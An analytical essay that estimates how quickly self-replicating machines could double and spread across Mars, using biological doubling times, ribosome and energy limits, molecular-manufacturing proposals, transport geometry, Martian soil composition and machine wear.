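Bacteria have the shortest doubling times on record. *Rationally designed chromosome fusion does not prevent rapid growth of Vibrio natriegens* (Ramming, Stukenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives a shortest doubling time of 20 minutes for *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, and less than 10 minutes for *Vibrio natriegens*, which lives in salt marshes. Both reach these speeds in rich broth, which supplies ready-made amino acids and vitamins. According to *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality*, the times below ten minutes come mainly from such broths and lasted only for short periods. Like Tesla's Shanghai plant, a bacterium in broth assembles finished components, so its speed is poor evidence of how fast anything could grow from rock and air.

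Algae and cyanobacteria (bacteria that live by photosynthesis) are a better comparison, because they make nearly everything they contain from carbon dioxide, water and dissolved salts. The strain in *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* doubled in 1.9 hours. Another, in *Genome Features and Biochemical Characteristics*, took 2.3 hours without extra carbon dioxide. According to *Cas9 deletion of lutein biosynthesis in the marine alga Picochlorum celeri*, that alga doubles in about two hours in strong light. Making nearly everything from simple ingredients therefore seems to lengthen the doubling time about sixfold compared with *E. coli* and twelvefold compared with *V. natriegens*.

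More familiar algae are slower. *Cell- and biological-based drug delivery vectors for cancer treatment* gives a doubling time of one to two days for *Chlorella vulgaris*, which people grow as a food supplement. Duckweeds, which are tiny floating plants, are the fastest-growing flowering plants and can double in about 30 hours. Young grasses with good light and plenty of water and fertiliser typically have a relative growth rate of 0.1 to 0.3 per day, so they double in two to seven days.

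| Organism | Doubling time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* (bacterium) | 9.8 minutes | Rich, salty broth |
| *Escherichia coli* (bacterium) | 20 minutes | Rich broth |
| UTEX 2973 (cyanobacterium) | 1.9 hours | 41 °C, constant light, 3% carbon dioxide |
| *Picochlorum celeri* (alga) | about 2 hours | Strong light |
| PCC 11801 (cyanobacterium) | 2.3 hours | 41 °C, strong light, ordinary air |
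| *Chlorella vulgaris* (alga) | 1 to 2 days | Optimised culture |
| Fastest duckweeds | about 30 hours | Nutrient solution, constant light |
| Fruit flies | 1 to 3 days | Ideal conditions |
| Grass seedlings | 2 to 7 days | Good light, water and fertiliser |
| Rats | about 6 weeks | Good conditions |

Biologists found the fastest photosynthetic strains by selecting for speed. They discovered *P. celeri* by growing mixed algae from natural waters under intense light and heat until the fastest took over. The ancestor of UTEX 2973 grew rapidly in 1955, but the stock in the University of Texas collection later slowed down and could no longer grow at 38 °C. Researchers recovered UTEX 2973, a fast strain, from a single colony in the collection's mixed culture. A stock that copies itself for decades can evidently get worse at it, and designers of self-replicating factories would need to guard against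 this.

### Why are cells so fast?

A cell is small enough for its parts to reach one another by drifting randomly through water, without conveyor belts. A molecule takes roughly x²/6D to drift a distance x, where D measures how quickly it spreads. For a typical protein in a bacterium, D is around 10 square micrometres per second, so the protein crosses a cell one micrometre wide in about a sixtieth of a second. Drifting a millimetre would take nearly five hours, because a thousandfold increase in distance multiplies the time by a million.

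Very small machines also repeat their movements quickly. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to the AI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside nerve cells and takes up to 200 steps a second. Each step is about 8 nanometres long, so kinesin travels roughly the length of a bacterium per second. At that speed, it would take about a week to cross a one-metre workbench.

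Supply also gets easier at small sizes. A cell takes in food through its surface, and a cell a tenth as wide has ten times as much surface per gram. Cells also do many jobs in parallel. A fast-growing *E. coli* contains tens of thousands of ribosomes, the molecular machines that make protein, and most are working at any moment.

Raw materials reach an algal cell already sorted into identical molecules, so it doesn't have to dig, crush or smelt anything. Mars's thin air still contains more than ten times as much carbon dioxide per cubic metre as Earth's, but liquid water in the open would soon freeze or boil away. Algae there would need covered, heated ponds, and could spread only as fast as those ponds were built.

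### What is the fastest a cell could double?

Ribosomes make all of a cell's protein, including the protein in new ribosomes. This limits how fast the cell can grow, and no improvement elsewhere in the cell can remove that limit.

The protein parts of an *E. coli* ribosome contain about 7,500 amino acids, and a working ribosome joins about 20 amino acids a second. It therefore needs

T = 7,500 / 20 = 375 seconds

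to make as much protein as it contains. This is a payback time, just like a solar panel's. If ribosomes made nothing except more ribosomes, they would double in 0.693 × 375 seconds, or a little over four minutes.

A cell made only of ribosomes could not feed itself, so some of its protein has to go into other things. If ribosomes receive a fraction f of the new protein, the doubling time is

0.693 × T / f

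In fast-growing *E. coli*, f is about a fifth. The formula then gives about 22 minutes, close to the measured 20.

If its ribosomes worked at the same speed, *V. natriegens* would have to put about 44% of its new protein into ribosomes to double in 9.8 minutes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Draft Genome Sequence of the Fast-Growing Marine Bacterium Vibrio natriegens*, say that such growth needs an extremely high rate of protein synthesis. The species does seem to have an unusually large capacity for making ribosomes. *Is faster always better?* reports that it has at least 13 copies of the genes for the ribosome's RNA, compared with 7 in *E. coli*.

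Copying the DNA takes longer than making a ribosome, but it limits doubling speed less. The *E. coli* chromosome has 4.6 million letters. The cell copies it in both directions from one starting point, at about 1,000 letters a second in each direction, and needs about 40 minutes to finish. It can still double in 20 minutes because it begins each round of copying before the previous round ends. *V. natriegens* has two chromosomes, so Ramming and colleagues fused them into one to test whether copying both at once explained its speed. The bacterium still grew rapidly.

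A factory could overlap slow steps in the same way, but it would have to keep more unfinished work on hand. Machine tools, the factory's counterpart to ribosomes, would be a bigger problem. By Binder's figures, they take 29 days to replace themselves, nearly 7,000 times as long as the six minutes or so a ribosome takes to replace its own protein.

### What happens when the pond fills up?

The short doubling times in the table are for uncrowded growth. In *Effect of mono- and dichromatic light quality on growth rates*, a cyanobacterium doubled every 3.5 hours in "optically thin" cultures, which are so dilute that the cells hardly shade one another. Nothing can grow like this for long, since a gram of algae that kept doubling every two hours would outweigh the Earth in less than eight days.

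Light usually limits growth outdoors, and a square metre of pond receives the same amount however many cells share it. *Picochlorum celeri as a model system for robust outdoor algal growth* reports that ponds of this alga at a test site in Arizona produced an average of 31.2 grams of algae per square metre per day for 111 days in the summer of 2020, and more than 40 grams on the best days.

By those figures, a pond can hold only a little algae before growth slows. If all the growth takes place in 12 hours of daylight, it averages 2.6 grams per square metre an hour. Algae that double every two hours add about 0.35 grams an hour for each gram already there. About 7.5 grams of algae would therefore add the full 2.6 grams an hour, so the pond can support two-hour doubling only while it holds less than that on each square metre.

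Beyond that point, growth is roughly linear, with each square metre of pond adding about 31 grams a day whether it holds 50 grams or 200. Going from 100 grams to 200 takes just over three days, and going from 200 to 400 would take more than six. Growth would slow before then, because cells also need energy for upkeep. Barten, Chin‐On and colleagues found in *Growth parameter estimation and model simulation for three industrially relevant microalgae* that a *Picochlorum* strain used about 8% of its own mass a day for maintenance. At that rate, upkeep would use up all 31 grams of daily growth once each square metre held about 400 grams.

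Growth can become exponential again if somebody keeps moving the surplus into new ponds. A pond with 100 grams of algae per square metre, an assumed round figure, needs 3.2 days to produce enough algae to fill another pond of the same size. The new ponds also produce algae as they fill, so the total pond area could double every 2.2 days. The same alga doubles about 27 times faster in a dilute flask.

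Grass is slower by this measure. A good pasture in spring might carry 200 grams of dry leaf per square metre and add 10 grams a day. Each square metre would need 20 days to grow enough leaf to cover another, but the total area could double in about two weeks at best because the newly covered ground would also grow leaf. If growth fell in proportion to Martian sunlight, the algae would take about five days to double and the grass about a month. The commenter's "a week or less" therefore holds for algae even in full ponds, but for grass only while the plants are young.

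A full pond is the better model for machines because they too must run on the sunlight that falls on their own ground. Dry algae contain about 20 MJ per kilogram, so the Arizona ponds stored only about 7 watts per square metre, perhaps 2 or 3% of the sunlight. Binder's plastic solar film would supply 40 watts per square metre and weigh about the same as the algae in the example. But an alga contains the machinery to copy itself, while making more film takes mines, chemical plants and robots.

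### Do organisms prove that machines could be as fast?

80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, which introduces an interview with the researcher, argues that because some complex organisms can copy themselves in days, a few months for an economy of machines to do the same "could be a conservative estimate".

Davidson and Hadshar make a more detailed comparison in *The Industrial Explosion*. They thought bacteria were too simple to rebuild an economy and looked for animals with brains, which can at least act on what they sense. Fruit flies double in days, but they are weak and not very clever, so Davidson and Hadshar also considered rats, which take about six weeks to double. They concluded that robots might eventually double in days or weeks, and described this as an upper bound on how fast they could double.

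In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected to the words "upper bound", arguing that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design, just as the cheetah is not the fastest possible runner. One of the two authors agreed and said the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Machines might double faster than flies, or they might have to be slower because flies could not rebuild an economy.

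The reader's point is a good one, and solar panels support it, since they collect several times more energy than a leaf does from the same light. But the cheetah is an awkward example, because engineers have long beaten evolution at single tasks and have never beaten it at copying a whole system. Cars easily outrun cheetahs, yet no set of machines has made a car from ore on its own, the way a cheetah makes a cub from the antelope it eats.

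Binder also objects that the fastest algae, which double every couple of hours, cannot generate electricity, form a stable large structure or move energy over long distances. He thinks nothing like them could power a real economy. Davidson and Hadshar see a similar problem with flies, which nobody can program because there is no "fruit-fly-readable code", whereas a computer chip will run any software in the right code. Most of what industrial machines must do, such as cutting steel or holding a furnace at 1,600 °C, has no counterpart in algae.

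In the same discussion, a reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that the energy payback time of solar panels would hold robot factories back. Another replied that physics allows a payback time of a day or two instead of a year, since duckweed achieves it. Binder's film, with a payback time of little more than a day, suggests that the reply is right about panels, but duckweed is much weaker evidence about the rest of the factory.

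Larger animals tend to take longer to double in number, with the doubling time rising roughly as the fourth root of body mass. A rat weighs about 300,000 times as much as a fruit fly, and the fourth root of 300,000 is about 23. If fruit flies double every two days, rats should take about 47 days, close to the six weeks in Davidson and Hadshar's article. A 100-kilogram animal would take about 200 days. The rule has large exceptions, such as humans, who take decades, but it suggests that organisms the size of industrial robots would double in months rather than days.

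One reader proposed avoiding this penalty by having AI redesign fruit flies so that they could multiply while small and then merge into large "biorobots" through a process similar to a caterpillar's metamorphosis. If a thousand one-milligram flies doubled in number every two days, their total mass would equal that of 10 billion 100-kilogram robots after about 50 doublings, or 100 days.

The arithmetic works only if the flies have enough food. If they needed two kilograms of feed for each kilogram of growth, the last doubling would use a billion tonnes in two days, about a third of the world's yearly cereal harvest. The biology is doubtful too. Someone replying on the article's side pointed out that metamorphosis rearranges one animal rather than combining millions, and that it was unclear how such creatures would take instructions. Another reader thought that designing them would require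 superintelligent knowledge of biology. The proposer answered that existing organisms at least show that the basic materials work, which has not yet been shown for molecular machines made from diamond.

### Would smaller machines be faster?

Engineers could try to exploit small size without copying biology. If a lathe one-fifth as long moves its tool at the same speed, it finishes each cut in a fifth of the time. Smaller machines can therefore process their own mass more quickly.

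The plan for the Autofac, the 50-kilogram robotic workshop proposed on LessWrong, relies on this. Its author began with an ordinary machine shop weighing 6,250 kilograms and estimated, from the prices of the machines, that a machinist would need about a year to build another. A professional machinist agreed. Making every machine one-fifth as long cuts the time to a fifth. Working around the clock cuts it to a quarter of that, and the robot's clumsiness doubles it. The result is

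1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years

or about five weeks.

The Autofac takes five weeks to turn about 60 kilograms of delivered steel castings, electronics and other supplies into a workshop. That time does not include making the supplies from rock. A steelworks cannot be scaled down as far as the lathes can, and the author guessed that the smallest practical batch of molten steel would be a cubic metre, enough for a hundred workshops.

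Each Autofac would also use 3 kilowatts continuously. Over five weeks, that is about 180 MJ per kilogram of new workshop, several times the energy needed to make the steel. On Mars, at 24 watts per square metre, one workshop would need 125 square metres of solar panels. Even with equipment as light as Binder's, the panels, cables and batteries would weigh about 175 kilograms, so the machines would have to build far more solar equipment than workshop. For the whole system to double in five weeks, its steelworks, chemical plants and panel factories would also have to double in that time.

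The scaling rule also fails at very small sizes. If it held at every size, a metre-wide workshop that copied itself in five weeks would take only three seconds if it were a micrometre wide. Bacteria of that size take at least nine minutes, even in broth. Chemical reactions and drifting molecules limit them, and neither speeds up just because the cell is smaller.

Shrinking machines would cause problems well before they were as small as bacteria. The Autofac paper notes that electric motors become relatively bulkier as they shrink. Friction and stickiness also start to matter more than weight, and Martian dust grains only a few micrometres across could jam a microscopic gear. Something would still have to crush the ore, because even a pebble is huge compared with a machine the size of a cell. Moderate shrinking, to a fifth or a tenth of today's size, looks more useful for workshops than for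 mines and furnaces.

### Could machines build with single molecules?

Nobody has yet built a system for atomically precise manufacturing, which would use molecular-scale machines to place atoms or molecules in specified positions. The goal is to work as fast as a cell but with materials that cells cannot make, such as diamond.

In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler gave the best-known estimate of how fast molecular machines could replicate. He imagined a machine of about a billion atoms that placed a million atoms a second, so it could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours, one machine would have become 68 billion. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, which Davidson and Hadshar cite, Drexler analysed larger factories full of molecular machinery and concluded that they could double their capital in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours).

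In 2000 Robert Freitas, who co-wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, estimated that the smallest plausible self-replicating machine could copy itself in perhaps 100 seconds at the fastest. He was studying machines that might escape and consume living things, and calculated that they could in theory eat the whole biosphere within hours. But replicating that fast would give off a great deal of heat. Keeping the extra warming to about 4 °C would slow the process to around 20 months.

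Drexler's machine floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals, like a bacterium in broth. On Mars, other equipment would have to collect carbon dioxide and water, turn them into exactly the right molecules, remove impurities and deliver the energy. The 17-minute copying time doesn't include any of these steps.

Chemists have also questioned whether the machine could work at all. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that controlling a reaction would mean controlling every atom around it, and that the "fingers" needed to do this would not fit in the space available. He added that atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that his design had no fingers and would instead press one reactive molecule against a chosen spot, letting ordinary chemistry form the bond. He said ribosomes already show that a programmable machine can join molecules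 in order. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals.

Drexler seems to have the stronger argument about fingers, since nobody needs to hold every atom to steer a reaction. Smalley's point about ribosomes is harder to dismiss. Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can make proteins, but proteins are much less suitable than metal or diamond for most industrial equipment. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the proposal, found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and recommended experiments.

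Laboratories have made some progress in placing single atoms. In 1989, researchers at IBM used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms to spell "IBM", and others have since placed single atoms in silicon to make electronic devices. These instruments are slow and huge compared with the things they build. At one atom a second, building Drexler's billion-atom machine would take 32 years. His estimate requires tips that work a million times faster and can build more tips.

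### How much less energy could manufacturing use?

Even perfect molecular machines would need energy to make their materials. The least work needed to turn one set of substances into another is the change in their Gibbs free energy, which chemists have measured for most common materials. Binder compared these minimums with the energy industry uses today.

| Material | Energy used today (MJ per kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ per kg) |
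|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Silicon switches | 66 | 8 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |

There is less room to save energy than the table suggests, because its figures for today include fuel that power stations waste when they turn heat into electricity. Without that loss, the best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have hardly changed the ratio. Getting closer to the minimum would usually take more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat, and in a fast-growing economy, building the heavier plants could take more energy than they saved. A process that reached the minimum would also have to run infinitely slowly.

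Producing a metal can take far more energy than the chemical minimum, as copper shows. Most copper ore contains sulphur, and burning the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the copper takes up. But miners have to crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, which uses far more energy than the chemistry. Mars has no free oxygen to burn the sulphur with, so robots there would also need energy to make oxygen.

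Plastics would also take more energy to make on Mars. In Binder's materials list, the carbon comes from coal, oil and gas, but Martian factories would have to split it from carbon dioxide. That raises the minimum energy for polyethylene from 17.5 to about 45 MJ per kilogram, based on a calculation from standard chemical data. Pure carbon, including diamond, needs at least 33 MJ per kilogram.

These minimums limit how much machinery can copy itself using the available sunlight. At 24 watts per square metre, machines that double every week have about 21 MJ per square metre available for copying themselves. Diamond machinery made at the thermodynamic minimum could therefore average at most about 630 grams per square metre, a solid layer less than a fifth of a millimetre thick. To double every three hours, as in *Nanosystems*, on the same power, it could average only about 10 grams per square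 metre, a layer three thousandths of a millimetre thick. Much the same limit applies to the alga, which can double every two hours only below about 7.5 grams per square metre.

Some parts of a solar-powered system are already close to the thinnest that physics allows. Each perovskite layer in Binder's film absorbs about 99% of the light it can use, and a much thinner layer would let more of that light through. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of battery can hold, and forming those bonds is also why building the battery takes so much energy. Molecular machines would face the same limits, and they would still need conductors to send power over long distances.

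If every material could be made with the minimum energy thermodynamics allows, the energy payback time of Binder's whole solar power system on Earth would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. In Martian sunlight it would be about eight days, which gives a doubling time of five to six days. This estimate leaves out the factories, which nearly doubled his figure for Earth. Machines that used power where they collected it would need no long transmission lines, and if they also stopped at night, they would need no batteries. Binder could not rule out doubling times of several days for this kind of energy production.

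The larger obstacles are engineering problems. No law of physics requires a factory to weigh hundreds of times as much as the panels it makes in a day, or a machine-tool industry to need 29 days to replace itself. Some manufacturing equipment, such as the ribosome, can replace itself in minutes. But there is no known design for a complete set of machines that weighs less than a kilogram per square metre, makes all its own parts from Martian air and rock, and doubles in a week.

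## Can doubling continue as the machines spread over the planet?

Every new machine needs empty ground. When the machines cover only a square kilometre, each is less than a kilometre from bare ground. Once they cover half of Mars, a factory in the middle of the covered area could be thousands of kilometres from the nearest free plot. It can keep contributing to growth only if something carries its output to the edge.

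### Growth at the edge

Suppose a round patch of machines has a radius of 100 km and spreads outwards by 100 km a year. Its radius is 200 km after one year, 300 km after two and 400 km after three, so its area grows fourfold, ninefold and sixteenfold. In general, a patch of starting radius r₀ whose edge moves at speed v has the area

A = π(r₀ + vt)²

which increases roughly with the square of time. The patch does keep doubling, but each doubling takes longer. The first takes five months and the fourth takes fourteen.

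Freitas and Merkle describe an extreme case, in which identical factories fit together like tiles and each can build a copy only on an empty plot next door. Square factories stop doubling after four generations and hexagonal ones after five, because the factories in the middle no longer have empty plots next to them. After that, only factories at the boundary can reproduce. For one layout of square plots, the number of factories after n generations is 2n² − 6n + 8. That gives 16 factories after four generations, the same as doubling, but only 1,204 after 26, when doubling would give 67 million. If each plot were a square mile and each generation took a year, covering Mars would take about 5,200 years.

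Factories with trucks would do far better, since those in the middle could send machines to the edge. Whether they could keep doubling would then depend on how fast the edge has to move.

### How fast must the edge move?

Let R be the radius of Mars, 3,390 km, and let f be the fraction of the planet that one round patch covers. The area of the patch is 4πR²f, and the length of its edge is 4πR√(f(1 − f)). An edge moving at speed v adds an area of v times its length per unit of time. Exponential growth at rate g has to add g times the whole area. Setting the two equal gives

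v = gR√(f/(1 − f))

The edge of a one-square-mile patch that doubles yearly must advance only about 320 metres a year. When the machines cover half of Mars, f/(1 − f) equals 1, so the edge must move at gR, the growth rate times the planet's radius. Since g is 0.693 divided by the doubling time, the edge must advance 0.693 × 3,390 km, or about 2,350 km, per doubling time. That is 6 km a day for yearly doubling, 14 km an hour for weekly doubling and 98 km an hour for daily doubling.

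Even 6 km a day is demanding. NASA's Perseverance rover has a top speed of about 150 metres an hour, so it would fall behind even if it drove day and night. Finished machinery also has to fill the ground behind the advancing edge. At 10 kilograms per square metre, each kilometre of edge would need 64,000 tonnes of new equipment a day, or a 40-tonne truckload every 54 seconds.

If the edge of the patch could advance only 1 km a day, yearly doubling would end when the patch covered about 2.4% of Mars, roughly 20 years after it started from one square mile. Covering the rest would take another 26 years, instead of the five or six needed if doubling continued. Yearly doubling also becomes harder to sustain once the patch covers half the planet, because its edge then shrinks as it closes in on the far side. At 90% cover, the edge would have to move three times as fast as at 50%.

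### Starting from many places

Growing from many patches at once avoids this problem, as Freitas and Merkle also suggest. Many small patches have much more total edge than one large patch of the same total area. If N equal patches are spread evenly over the planet, each edge needs to advance at only gR/√(2N − 1) when half the planet is covered.

| Number of patches | Advance per doubling time | Doubling yearly | Doubling weekly | Doubling daily |
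|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,350 km | 6 km a day | 14 km an hour | 98 km an hour |
| 100 | 167 km | 460 m a day | 1 km an hour | 7 km an hour |
| 10,000 | 17 km | 46 m a day | 100 m an hour | 690 m an hour |
| 1 million | 1.7 km | 5 m a day | 10 m an hour | 69 m an hour |

A hundred patches would be enough for yearly doubling, and they need not all come from Earth. A thin colony that started from one square mile would weigh about 3.3 million tonnes after seven doublings, and could divide into 100 seeds of 33,000 tonnes each. Seeds of that size are much more likely to make all their own parts than the 100-tonne seed a single rocket could land.

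Dividing the colony slows growth little except during the journey, because the total mass of machinery stays the same. The farthest site is half the planet's circumference away, or 10,650 km. Trucks that averaged 20 km an hour for twelve hours a day would get there in about six weeks. That is a short delay for an industry that doubles every year, but an industry that doubled every week would miss six doublings, and one that doubled every day could not use trucks for this journey.

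Rockets could reach the far side in about an hour. Ellery and Muscatello mention a proposed Mars "hopper" that would refuel itself for each jump by splitting carbon dioxide from the air into carbon monoxide and oxygen. This propellant is weak, and by a rough calculation, making enough of it for a flight to the far side would take one to two times as much energy as making the cargo. A colony could use that much energy to send its seeds, which travel only once, but probably not to move most of its machinery.

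### What do transport delays cost?

Materials also have to travel between mines, smelters and factories, and because they are unused on the way, the travel time acts like a construction lag. Binder tested this for his lightweight solar power system by adding the same delay to every link in its supply chain. Most of the energy in the system passes through two or three journeys between the mine and the finished solar field, so a delay of ten days per link delays it by 20 to 30 days. Even with twelve days per link, the doubling times of his four designs stayed between about ten days and a month.

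The table extends this to Mars using the earlier lag formula for factory construction and assumes 2.5 journeys per material. The middle column starts from the 24-day doubling time estimated for Binder's system in the weaker Martian sunlight.

| Delay per link | Would double in 7 days without delays | Would double in 24 days | Would double in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9 days | 26 days | 12 months |
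| 5 days | 13 days | 32 days | 12 months |
| 12 days | 20 days | 40 days | 13 months |
| 30 days | 33 days | 58 days | 14 months |

Slow transport would therefore greatly lengthen a weekly doubling time but barely affect a yearly one. Complex machines such as robots would be delayed more than the table indicates, because their parts pass through many more than two or three factories.

On Earth, ships carry most heavy cargo over long distances. They use at most a tenth as much energy per tonne as trucks and need no road. Mars has no seas, rivers, ports or roads, so everything would have to go overland at first. If the machines grew outward from one patch, then as they went from covering half the planet to covering all of it, the average kilogram of new machinery would have to travel at least 3,900 km, or about 16 days at 240 km a day. With 100 patches, the distance would fall to about 260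 km, roughly a day's drive.

The energy needed for transport is a smaller problem than the delay. At the rate Binder uses for a 40-tonne truck on Earth, moving a kilogram 3,900 km takes 3.2 MJ, about 6% of the 50 MJ assumed for making it. Rough ground would raise that figure, although Mars's weaker gravity would lower it. The machines could also build railways. A grid of lines 100 km apart, with 120 tonnes of steel rail per kilometre, would add only 2.4 grams per square metre to a layer of 10 kilograms per square metre.

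### Where would 1.4 trillion tonnes of material come from?

A layer of machines covering Mars at 10 kilograms per square metre would contain 1.4 trillion tonnes of material. The world makes roughly 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, so that equals about 750 years of steel production. Half of it would be made in the last doubling. With yearly doubling, the Martian factories would have to produce nearly 400 times as much in their final year as all of Earth's steelworks do now.

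Machines spreading over Mars could find the common elements almost anywhere, so they wouldn't have to haul them from a few rich mines. *Elemental Composition of the Martian Crust* (McSween, Taylor and Wyatt, 2009) combines measurements from orbiters, rovers and Martian meteorites. It concludes that the crust is mostly basalt, a dark volcanic rock, and that the sediments covering much of the surface have largely kept its composition.

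The Curiosity rover's measurements of windblown soil at a site called Rocknest let us estimate how deep the machines would have to dig. By weight, the soil's crystalline grains are about 49% silicon dioxide, 14% iron oxide and 13% aluminium oxide. The table assumes that the rest of the soil is similar, that a cubic metre weighs 1.5 tonnes, and that the machines recover every atom. The amounts of iron, aluminium and silicon needed are illustrative. The amount of copper is what Binder's solar power system would need, and the concentration of copper in the soil is a guess.

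| Element | Needed per square metre | Share of soil | Soil processed per square metre | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 6 kg | 10.8% | 55 kg | 3.7 cm |
| Aluminium | 2 kg | 6.9% | 29 kg | 1.9 cm |
| Silicon | 1 kg | 23% | 4 kg | 0.3 cm |
| Copper | 35 g | 10 parts per million | 3,500 kg | 2.3 m |

The same soil can supply all the common elements, so a layer less than 4 cm deep would be enough for iron, aluminium and silicon together. In practice the machines would dig deeper, because about seven-eighths of the iron at Rocknest is in silicate minerals such as olivine, which are hard to separate with a magnet and harder to break down than iron ore. If the machines used only iron oxides, they would have to dig about 30 cm. The gamma-ray instrument on the Mars Odyssey orbiter measured the soil's composition to roughly that depth, so the estimate doesn't depend on what lies further down.

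The carbon would come from the Martian atmosphere, which holds about 43 kilograms of it above each square metre of ground. The last kilogram of the recipe, mostly plastic, would use about 2% of that carbon. The plastic would also need hydrogen from about 1.5 kilograms of water. Ellery and Muscatello report that minerals at lower latitudes contain 2 to 13% water, so a 5 cm layer of even the driest would supply enough. But covering the planet with dense factories, at 1,000 kilograms per square metre, would require digging up the whole surface to a depth of nearly four metres and, with the same recipe, would take more than twice as much carbon as the air contains.

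### Would scarce metals run out?

Copper is harder to obtain. At ten parts per million, a tonne of it would be scattered through 100,000 tonnes of soil, 500 times as much rock as copper miners on Earth process per tonne. Better deposits probably exist, but nobody has found one on Mars. Ellery and Muscatello point to large impact craters, like the one at Sudbury in Canada, and to Tharsis, a volcanic bulge 4,000 km across, because similar volcanic provinces on Earth often contain copper and nickel.

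Ellery and Muscatello would use nickel from meteorites on the surface instead of copper. There might be enough of it for the first factories, but probably not for the whole planet. Aluminium looks like the better substitute at this scale. Well under a kilogram of soil would yield enough to replace the 35 grams of copper. Ellery and Muscatello avoid extracting aluminium to keep their factory simple, but an industry that had already covered a tenth of Mars could add another kind of smelter.

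A metal can be rare without being a problem if the machines need little of it, as with zinc. *The composition of Mars* (2019) estimates 40 to 45 parts per million of zinc in the rocky part of the planet, and the other estimates it discusses range from 19 to 70. Binder's system needs less than a gram of zinc per square metre. If the soil held as much zinc as the average for the planet's rock, a layer one to three centimetres deep would supply enough.

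Extracting such dilute metals would still be difficult. Ellery and Muscatello note that ordinary smelting leaves too much waste when a metal is this scarce, and that the alternatives need specialised resins or solvents, which the factories would also have to make. The machines would therefore probably use common elements wherever they could, and a few distant mines could supply the scarce metals they still needed. Deliveries would take weeks, but these metals account for so little of the system's energy that the delay would hardly affect growth if the factories kept stocks.

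### Ice, slopes and sand

The polar regions would be harder to cover than the rest of Mars. The two permanent ice caps occupy about 0.6% of the planet, based on the diameters Ellery and Muscatello give. The cold regions around them are much larger, with 13% of Mars lying above 60° latitude. Over a year, the poles receive about half as much sunlight as the planetary average, all of it in one half of the year. In winter, carbon dioxide freezes out of the air and buries the ground. Solar panels there would take about twice as long to generate as much energy as it took to make them, and heavy frost could crush a thin plastic film.

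Mars's largest mountains and basins are smaller obstacles than their size suggests, because their slopes are gentle on average. Olympus Mons is 24 km high but 550 km across, so its average slope is only about 5°. Hellas, an impact basin 9 km deep, is so wide that its sides slope by half a degree on average. The main obstacles are cliffs, crater walls and canyon sides. Measurements by the Viking landers and the Sojourner rover suggest that loose drifts start to slide at slopes of 14 to 28°, while crusty soil can hold at 28 to 42°. Robots could staple film to a moderately steep slope, but they should not dig there.

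Sand dunes cover roughly 1% of Mars, mostly near the north pole. They typically move about a metre a year or less, so film that lasts only a few years would usually wear out before a dune buried it.

If steep slopes and dunes outside the polar regions add another 5%, a rough guess, then 18% of Mars is difficult. If each square metre of difficult ground took three times as much machinery and work as ordinary ground, an industry that doubled yearly would finish about eight months late. The delay is short because the machines would reach the difficult ground last, when they could use the output of the other 82% of the planet. Leaving the difficult ground bare would let them finish about three and a half months sooner than covering a planet that was easy everywhere.

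### Replacing worn machines

A fast-growing industry uses little of its output for replacements, because most of its machines are new. If machines last ten years and their number doubles every year, the ones wearing out today were built when output was about a thousandth of what it is now. Once growth stops, the machines get older on average, and replacing them takes a much larger share of output.

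*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) proposed landing one seed on Mars to build 1,000 to 10,000 exploring rovers. In that plan, each rover would last ten years or more, and the small probes the rovers left behind would last about one year. The table uses both lifetimes, and one in between, for machines whose number doubles every year.

| Lifetime | Share of output spent on replacements during growth | Share needed once machines cover Mars |
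|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 72% |
| 3 years | 12.5% | 42% |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 14% |

The first row shows that Binder's one-year solar panels suit an industry that doubles in weeks, not one that doubles in a year. His solar equipment would make up about 1.4 of the 10 kilograms on each square metre. If it lasted only a year and everything else lasted ten, wear would lengthen the doubling time from twelve months to fourteen. Solar equipment that lasted three years would cut the delay to about a week per doubling, if the extra durability added little weight.

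Half of all the machines would be built in the final year of growth, so if each lasted ten years, about half would wear out in a single year, a decade after the planet was full. Planners could spread out the work by replacing some machines early, and could melt down old ones instead of digging up new material. On average, replacing a tenth of the layer each year would use about 7% of the planet's solar electricity supply of 24 watts per square metre.

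### How much later would the machines finish?

The pessimistic estimate comes from population biology. Freitas and Merkle give the logistic equation, in which growth slows as a population N approaches the largest number K that its surroundings can support:

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K)

Under the logistic equation, each machine reproduces at half its original rate when half the planet is covered, and at a tenth when 90% is covered. Starting from one square mile with an initial doubling time of one year, the machines would cover half of Mars after 26 years, 90% after 29 and 99% after 32. The equation suits seeds that scatter at random, many of which land on occupied ground and die. Robots with a map could send every new machine to an empty plot, so crowding should slow them much less.

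The table adds up the delays for a better-organised industry. It assumes 100 patches and five days of transport per link over the last ten doublings, and it treats 18% of the planet as difficult ground. The row on wear assumes that solar equipment lasts three years.

| Cause of delay | Doubling yearly | Doubling weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying seeds to new sites by truck | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Transport between factories | 3 months | 9 weeks |
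| Difficult ground | 8 months | 5 days |
| Wear during the last ten doublings | 2 to 3 months | almost none |
| Waiting for the polar winter to end | almost none | up to 11 months |

Machines that double yearly would finish about 15 months late, after 27 years instead of 26. The last stage would take them more than a year anyway, so they could cover each polar region during its summer.

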